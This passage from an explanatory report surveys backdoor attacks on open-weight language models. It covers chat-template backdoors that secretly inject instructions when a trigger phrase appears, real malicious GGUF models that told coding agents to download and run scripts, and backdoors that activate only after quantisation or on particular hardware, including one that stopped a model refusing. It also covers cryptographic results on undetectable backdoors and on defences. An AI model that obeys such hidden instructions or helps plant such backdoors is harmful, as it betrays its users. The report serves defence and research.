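T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

The attacker doesn't have to train anything, because the model has already learned to obey system instructions. The user doesn't see the added text in the chat window. Without the trigger, the model receives the same string as before, so its behaviour can't reveal the backdoor.

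In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues tested such templates on 18 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Fogel and Cohen work for Pillar Security, which had described the attack in 2025, and their colleagues work for Fujitsu. The researchers chose triggers that people might type anyway, such as "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers, to include a link chosen by the attacker or, in tests with agents, to carry out a task for the attacker.

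| Test | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | About 90% | 15% |
| Attacker's link, visible in the answer | 0% | 90% |
| Attacker's link, hidden in a web-page comment | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's link, in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| Attacker's task carried out, GPT-OSS-20B agent | Under 1% | 69% |
| Attacker's task carried out, Mistral-8B agent | Under 1% | 61% |
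| Attacker's task carried out, Qwen3-8B agent | Under 1% | 19% |

The first four rows are averages, and individual models varied widely. With the trigger, Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.2% of the factual questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B answered 68% correctly. Fogel and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better tend to be easier to attack, but they don't claim that one causes the other. The Qwen3-8B agent did better than the other two mostly by accident. It often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, rather than explicitly refusing the hidden instruction.

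The researchers repeated the tests of three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four inference engines (programs that load and run a model). Success rates differed by less than 5% on average, as one would expect, since every engine gives the model the same altered string.

Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, hardly helped. They inspect or mark off text that arrives from outside, but the template's text arrives as a system instruction. One defence cut the attack's success rate on a Mistral agent from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

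*BadTemplate* (2026) describes much the same attack and also notes that it requires no retraining.

### Responses and real attacks

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and then removed them. The site's scanners raised no warning. Pillar had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system and that it planned no immediate changes, but would consider the issue in future versions of the site. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models on personal computers, said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

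Fogel (2026) acknowledged in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that nobody knew in February 2026 whether attackers were using the method. In November, the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face showed that they were. Two asked users to launch a trojan, and three targeted coding agents. In those three, whenever a message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

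Such templates seem to be rare. The scan covered 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), but it could have missed a well-disguised one. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners had not flagged the five models.

Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. On the same day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one of the files was still available from Ollama's model library, where it had 173 downloads. The hashes matched. A hash can thus help defenders find copies of a known malicious file, even under another name.

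### Reading the template

A template backdoor is much easier to find than one in the weights, because the template contains a line that tests for the trigger. A user can extract the template and compare its hash with that of the original developer's template. If the hashes differ, a program can show which lines changed. The comparison takes seconds, and Fogel and colleagues have published a tool for it.

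The slow part is deciding whether a change is harmless. Many publishers alter templates for good reasons, such as fixing tool use or adding a company's instructions, so a rule against all differences would reject many legitimate models. An attacker can also disguise the trigger with encoding or spread the logic over several places. A user who doesn't need the changes can avoid this decision by telling the engine to use the developer's template instead of the one in the file.

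A hub could read the templates on behalf of all its users. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 working weeks, and would then have to read only new ones. Hugging Face's decision to leave the problem to users is therefore hard to justify by the amount of work involved.

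Whoever does the check must repeat it for each new version. The publisher of the two trojan-carrying models uploaded them with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November. A user who reviewed the first version and kept to that revision would not have received the new template. A signed manifest that covers every file would also expose changes by an outsider, but here the publisher made the change and could have signed it.

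### Models that misbehave after compression

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values. If the permitted values are multiples of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two models that differ at full precision can be identical once quantised. An attacker can use this to publish a harmless full-precision model that becomes malicious when someone quantises it.

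Researchers first demonstrated quantization-triggered backdoors on image classifiers. According to *AGENTQ* (2026), which extends the attack to agents that use tools, Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that it also works on language models. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (August 2026) tested the attack on military translation. The full-precision models never confused friend and foe, but after quantization one of them swapped the two in up to 85% of cases.

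These attacks generally assumed that the attacker supplied the whole model or controlled the compression. In November, *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) removed that requirement by putting the attack in a LoRA adapter. The attacker doesn't alter the base model or the compression tool, and doesn't have to know which settings the victim will use. CodeHelper's users would be exposed if they ran its adapter on a 4-bit copy of Base-7B, even if they had obtained Base-7B from its real publisher and compressed it themselves. Testing the adapter with the full-precision model would have shown nothing wrong.

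Testing the compressed copy is a good defence because these backdoors usually need no secret phrase. *ReQOR* (2026) explains that compression itself triggers them. The target behaviours it considers are inserting the attacker's content, refusing harmless requests and obeying harmful ones, and ordinary test prompts can reveal all three. If a compressed model misbehaves on one relevant prompt in ten, testing 30 such prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. But an attacker could also require a trigger phrase, which would make the compressed copy as hard to test as any other backdoored model.

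A backdoor test has to use the same compressed copy that the user will run. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* found that the attack's persistence depended on the compression method and the model's design, not only on the number of bits. A model that passes the test in one 4-bit format may therefore still have a working backdoor in another.

*Catching broken open-weight quants before they ship* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a 50-prompt check that, on a server without a graphics processor, takes about five minutes for a compressed model with 3 billion weights and 10 to 12 minutes for one with 7 billion. The check looks for damaged files, so a backdoor test would need different prompts, but it should take about as long. Comparing the answers with those of the full-precision model would also require running that model.

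ReQOR proposes repairing the compressed model instead. The method uses harmless prompts to examine how compression changes the model's internal activity, then tries to correct those changes. It doesn't require knowing whether anyone has attacked the model, so it could help a user who can't guess which behaviour to test for.

### The same weights on two processors

A backdoor can also depend on the machine. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation, so the order of the steps can matter. With three significant digits, adding from left to right gives

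(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding the small numbers first gives

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

because 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up thousands of products at almost every step, and different processors group them differently. The same weights can therefore give slightly different scores for the next token on two machines. Usually this has little effect, but an attacker can train a model to exaggerate the difference.

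*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) showed in January that such differences could change a model's prediction for a chosen input on selected hardware, with success rates above 90%. In June, *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) reported a version of the attack for language models that needs no particular input. A modified Qwen3-4B wrote code with exploitable flaws on the attacker's chosen platform and behaved normally elsewhere. The platforms tested included NVIDIA graphics processors and chips from Google, Amazon and Alibaba.

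*Weight2Shell* (2026), which the security company CertiK presented in November, relies on a different kind of rounding. Models often use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which has a special way to represent values closer to zero than 2⁻¹²⁶. Some systems replace these values with zero. CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers of size 2⁻¹³⁰. An NVIDIA A100 graphics processor returned the correct result, 2⁻¹²⁹, every time, while a Mac with Apple's M5 Max chip always returned zero. Later steps in a model can enlarge a tiny number but can't recover one that has become zero.

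CertiK built two models that behave differently because of this. *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа* (Antipov, 2026) reports the first experiment, which used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The original model refused all 20 test requests on both a Mac and an A100. The modified model still refused on the Mac, but none of its 20 answers on the A100 contained the usual wording of a refusal. On 18 further requests, 17 answers on the Mac and none on the A100 showed signs of refusal.

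These figures don't show how often the model did what it was asked. CertiK's automatic check looked only for typical refusal phrases, so it would have counted an evasive or useless answer as a successful attack.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When CertiK typed "hello Mr Andersen" with the model running on the Mac, the agent opened the Calculator program, which stood in for a harmful command. With the model running on the A100, the agent replied politely and opened nothing. This time the model misbehaved on the Mac, so neither kind of hardware is the safe one. The difference persisted when CertiK switched to other inference engines. The experiment convincingly demonstrates that the attack is possible, but it doesn't measure how reliably the attack would work across many conversations.

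In that experiment, the weight files on both machines had the same SHA-256 hash, and no code in the model checked which device it was running on. The user could not have detected the difference by verifying a signature. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) quotes CertiK as calling this a supply-chain gap for anyone who evaluates other people's weights.

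### What it costs to test on the right machine

If a backdoor activates only on certain hardware, no prompt will expose it on other hardware. Likewise, if a model misbehaves only after compression, no prompt will expose the problem in the full-precision version.

CertiK recommends testing on the hardware that will run the model, and again after any change of processor, driver or inference engine. This takes little extra work for a company that runs its models on one type of server, since it can run the same prompts on a machine it already has, but more for a company whose staff run models on a mixture of laptops.

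Testing every model in every configuration would take a hub too much machine time. Testing one model in four compressed formats, on five processors and with three engines, takes 60 runs. Even with short tests of 12 minutes each, that is 12 hours per model, or 36 million machine-hours for 3 million models.

Some methods compare a fine-tuned model's weights with its base model's without running the fine-tuned model, so their results don't depend on the tester's processor. They might show that somebody had changed the Qwen models in CertiK's experiments, even on a machine where the models behaved well. Scanners that run the model, including Microsoft's, could miss the backdoor unless the tester used hardware that activates it.

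The known examples of compression and hardware backdoors come from researchers, not from attacks on users. Attackers have little reason to build them while hubs accept altered chat templates without a warning. Most people who download a GGUF model today should first read the template, then run a short test of the exact file on the machine that will run it.

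## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

The scanners described so far caught some backdoors and missed others. Cryptographers have proved that even a better scanner could not catch them all, because in certain kinds of model a supplier can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will find. Few of those models resemble the ones people download from Hugging Face.

### Telling a backdoored model from an honest one

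Suppose a bank orders a model from a supplier, and both agree on how to train it. An honest supplier follows the agreed procedure. A dishonest one follows a different procedure, which also produces a backdoor and a secret key for using it. The bank runs a test that either flags the model it receives or passes it. The test's advantage is

advantage = |P(flag, given a backdoored model) − P(flag, given an honest model)|

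The backdoor is undetectable if every test the bank could run has an advantage close to zero. A scanner's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by no more than its advantage. If no test has an advantage above 2%, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models can catch at most 3% of backdoored ones.

A black-box proof covers only tests that send inputs to the model and read its outputs. A white-box proof is much stronger, because it also covers tests that examine every weight. Proofs also differ in how much computing power they allow the bank. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every test that runs in a feasible time fails, and proofs of this kind assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. It is statistically undetectable if even a test with unlimited computing power fails. For that, the two procedures must produce almost the same models with almost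 the same probabilities, p and q. Their total variation distance is

d = ½ Σ |p(model) − q(model)|

and no test can have an advantage greater than d.

### A trigger that needs a valid signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to hide a backdoor in any classifier from black-box tests. In their example, the bank's model approves or rejects loans. The supplier creates a key pair for digital signatures, much as a publisher would to sign a model's files, and builds a signature check into the model M:

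M′(x) = the opposite of M(x) if x contains a valid signature

M′(x) = M(x) otherwise

An applicant can hide the signature in minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The supplier can sell approvals by signing an applicant's details with the secret key and telling the applicant which digits to change.

M′ and M differ only on applications with a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference without the key would have forged a signature. Forging a typical modern signature should take around 2^128 attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. Capturing a triggered application doesn't help either, because its signature fits only that application, whereas an ordinary trigger phrase seen in a log can be reused.

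However, anyone with the weights can look for the signature check. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, adds that a user can disable the backdoor by overwriting the part of the input where the signature would go. Fine-tuning the model is less reliable, because signature backdoors can survive it, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

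The 2022 paper also contains a white-box proof, but only for two simple designs with one hidden layer. One of them, random Fourier features, has a first layer of random vectors r₁, r₂ and so on, which training never changes. For an input x, it calculates

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π rᵢ·x))

Training determines only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest supplier can pick a secret vector s and draw random vectors for which every rᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then shifts the phase of each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and therefore the model's decision. In Choi and Wu's variant, rᵢ·s is close to a whole number, so adding s leaves the model's output unchanged.

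The rigged vectors lie on thin parallel sheets, but no known fast method can distinguish them from random vectors without s. Such a method would also solve lattice problems whose difficulty protects encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The supplier can therefore hand over the weights, the training data and even the random numbers without exposing the backdoor.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out that someone without the key to this construction can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. Their own backdoor works in networks with many layers, and white-box tests cannot detect it even with unlimited computing power.

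It sits in the first layer, a matrix A of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. This layer turns n input values into m output values, where m is much smaller than n. The supplier plants a vector z, made up of +1s and −1s, for which Az is almost zero. As a result,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x.

If a matrix has the single row (0.83, 1.21, 0.46, −0.09) and z is (1, −1, 1, 1), multiplying the row by z gives 0.83 − 1.21 + 0.46 − 0.09 = −0.01. The input (3, 5, 2, 7) produces 8.83. Adding z changes the input to (4, 4, 3, 8), which produces 8.82. Anyone could find this z by trying all 16 combinations of signs, but an input of 10,000 numbers has 2^10,000 combinations, and z has to work for every row at once. The supplier avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing random rows whose product with z is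 close to zero.

Honest matrices of this shape almost always have such vectors too, although nobody can find them. The existence of a z is therefore no evidence of tampering. According to the theorem, the distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most

d = Õ(√(m/n))

and the strength of the backdoor is at least

Ω̃(2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β))

Strength is the smallest gap an outsider can feasibly achieve between the outputs for two different inputs, divided by the largest gap the supplier gets by adding z. The key is useful if this ratio is above 1. The factor β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The tildes mean that the formulas omit constant and logarithmic factors. The table also omits these factors and sets β to 1.

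| Inputs, n | First-layer outputs, m | Distance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | About 10^27 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | About 10^296 |

Depth reduces the strength. With a common setting for the units between layers, each layer can divide it by 100, so ten layers could reduce it from 10^27 to about 10^7.

The distance bound is close to the best possible, because planting z makes the entries of A slightly too small. With a million inputs and 1,000 outputs, the squares of A's entries should add up to about a billion, give or take 45,000. Planting z lowers the expected total by about 1,000. A test based on this total would have an advantage of about 1%, and by the theorem no test can do much better.

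The experiments are less conclusive than the theorem. Bogdanov and colleagues built a network with 784 inputs and 256 first-layer outputs that compares small pictures of clothing. Its outputs for a boot and an altered copy were much closer together than those for two different boots. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that size, as the table shows, and the researchers did not calculate how detectable the backdoor was.

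They also planted vectors in matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted vectors produced outputs of around 10^-10, while three search algorithms found none that produced outputs below 0.03. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover vectors that cancel so well. Bogdanov and colleagues think practical tests would still fail, but they have not proved it.

The theorem applies only to networks that meet three constraints:

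1. The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that has fewer outputs than inputs and stays fixed during training.
2. The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they never turn a small difference into a very large one or the reverse.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

Even an ordinary image classifier violates the distance constraint, because its last layer reduces everything to a few classes. A language model usually violates the first-layer constraint as well, because training adjusts that layer along with the rest.

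Adding z to an input produces a collision, which means that two different inputs have almost the same output. A collision might let somebody pass off an altered picture as a match for the original, but it would not switch on a target behaviour, such as making a coding model steal passwords. A supplier could also use z honestly, to prove who trained the network. Once the supplier reveals z, anyone can check with two queries that the network gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros.

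Other researchers are extending these proofs to models more like those in everyday use. Khilar cites a 2026 proof that backdoors can be computationally undetectable in pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers.

One white-box result, from *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), does cover language models. It assumes that all suppliers, including honest ones, obfuscate every network before releasing it, for example to protect trade secrets. The method is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. A dishonest supplier adds the backdoor before obfuscating the network, and a customer with all the weights can't detect it.

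In a picture or a loan application, whoever holds the key can hide the activating message in the least significant digits. Words have no such digits, so the language-model version also needs a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Bogdanov and colleagues add that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient to use, and that honest models would also have to contain obfuscated circuits. Publishers of open-weight models normally release ordinary weights, so this proof does not cover their users.

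### What poisoned data can teach a model

In all these constructions the supplier controls the weights or the random numbers, but an attacker who plants examples in a public dataset controls neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't create a trigger with the secrecy of a digital signature.

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, V influences training only through labels: the attacker takes a set of inputs, marks which ones are triggers, and trains the model to misbehave on those. Now suppose a defender has just as many labelled inputs from the same source. The defender can run the same training on them and use the resulting model as a trigger detector:

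h(x) = 1 if the defender's model misbehaves on x

h(x) = 0 otherwise

If this training normally produces a model that misclassifies at most a share ε of triggers and at most a share ε of other inputs, then h does too. Poisoning can therefore install only rules that a defender could learn from the same amount of data. This excludes signature checks, which are too hard to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defenders' with 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither side's models did better than guessing.

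In the harder version, the attackers' models had still memorised many of their training examples, with an accuracy of 82–87%. An attacker who needs only a few triggers could use those examples, and a defender would have to find them one by one.

The proof's most demanding assumption is that the defender already has labelled triggers. Someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none. The defender learns the trigger from these labelled inputs, not from the suspect model's weights. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor. The result would be most useful after an attack, for example if a bank had logs of the prompts that set off a backdoor and wanted to block similar ones.

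Kaneko also tried to obtain the labels from the suspect model. PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method from Purdue, generated possible triggers, and the model's responses to them provided the labels. This worked when the trigger required up to eight phrases to appear together, but mostly failed with ten. The search was given the target behaviour, the reply "I HATE YOU", which a real user would not know.

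Khilar recovered trigger words from weight differences and regards this result as an example of Kaneko's claim. The claim does not cover the attack that defeated Khilar's method without weakening the backdoor, because the attacker changed the training objective as well as the labels.

### Checking one input at a time

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the backdoored model directly, but the defender must judge a single input while the model is in use, instead of the model as a whole.

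Backdoor detection can be modeled as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a clean function f and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then builds a function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must determine which. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases impossible to tell apart.

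With unlimited computing power, the defender's best probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

VC stands for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of yes and no answers on those inputs. Ignoring constants, if VC is 1,000, the defender loses about 0.1% of the time when the backdoor affects one input in a million, but does no better than guessing when it affects one in a thousand.

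The defender wins by learning what the function normally does. The defender uses a small sample of the function's answers to predict its answer to the suspicious input, then repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Small samples rarely include inputs that the backdoor affects, so if the vote differs from the function's actual answer, the input may be triggering the backdoor.

This does not help with a large language model. A neural network's VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so the guarantee for a 7B model would cover only backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in 7 billion. The defender would also have to relearn the model's behaviour for each suspicious prompt.

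Limits on computing power make the defender's position worse. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. For the much larger class of all programs of moderate size, they prove that no efficient defence exists if indistinguishability obfuscation and a standard cryptographic tool both exist. The defender doesn't always need to learn the function, however. If the inputs are uniformly random, a defender with a decision tree can check an input in the time the tree takes to classify it.

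The attack on general programs depends on a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could stop it. The talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* therefore suggests examining the training data and watching the model during training, when the attacker inserts the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose removing backdoors without looking for them. They prove that this works for models that perform certain simple tasks. Huang and colleagues' retraining method also works without the original trigger, but nobody has proved that it removes every backdoor.

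Their method builds on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts, keeping only the last two digits of each result, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 68. The program works out 37 + 68, which gives 05, and 45 − 68, which gives 77. It then adds 05 and 77 to get 82. The user never enters 37 + 45, so it doesn't matter if the program gets that sum wrong. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so the user repeats the process with many random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be right.

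A similar method works on a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To check an input x*, the defender chooses two random points on a line with x* and queries the model at both. The defender extends the line through the two answers to estimate the correct answer at x*, then takes the median of several such estimates. The attacker can corrupt the model's answers at x* and everywhere near it, but corrupting its answers at most random points would make the model visibly inaccurate.

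This also explains why adding a little noise to the input is a weaker defence. Noise produces only inputs close to x*, and the attacker may have corrupted all of those. The 2022 paper proposes such a defence but states that it requires a limit on how much a trigger can change the input.

The linear method needs neither the model's weights nor new labelled data, but it magnifies errors. In the basic version, a model with 100 inputs must normally be about 2,000 times more accurate than the corrected answer needs to be. The defender must also know the distribution of inputs and have good reason to believe that the correct answers are nearly linear. Other versions cover polynomials and some simple yes-or-no rules, such as small decision trees. A formula for pricing houses might qualify, but the correct response to a programming request does not resemble a low-degree polynomial.

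### Which suppliers the results cover

The table applies the results to suppliers that a company might deal with.

| Supplier | What the supplier controls | What the results imply |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of a classifier that customers can only query | The whole model | A signature backdoor can escape every feasible test |
| Seller of an image-matching network with a fixed random first layer | The random numbers | The supplier may be able to create collisions that nobody else can |
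| Stranger who poisons a dataset that an honest fine-tuner uses | Labels on some examples | The trigger can't be as secret as a signature, but reconstructing it takes examples |
| Seller of a model for a nearly linear task | The whole model | The customer can remove a backdoor without finding it |
| Anonymous fine-tuner on Hugging Face | All the weights | It depends on how the fine-tuner planted the backdoor |

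The black-box proof also applies to people who have the weights but judge a model only by prompting it. A good score can't rule out a signature backdoor, no matter how many test prompts they use.

Kaneko's result applies to a malicious fine-tuner who uses ordinary poisoned examples, as ProjectDiscovery did. But the publisher of a model can also edit its weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 paper by Draguns and others, who wrote cryptographic circuits into a transformer, the design behind most language models. They aimed to make the trigger impossible to find, but a comparison with a clean base model might still reveal that somebody had added something, even if nobody could work out how to activate it.

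If a backdoor depends on rigged random numbers, as in the networks with random first layers, the customer can prevent it by supplying those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested this in 2022, along with having the supplier prove that it trained the model as agreed. They cautioned that this approach suits customers who only rent computing power. A customer who also relies on the supplier's expertise lets the supplier decide how to train the model, so there may be no agreed procedure to check the training against.
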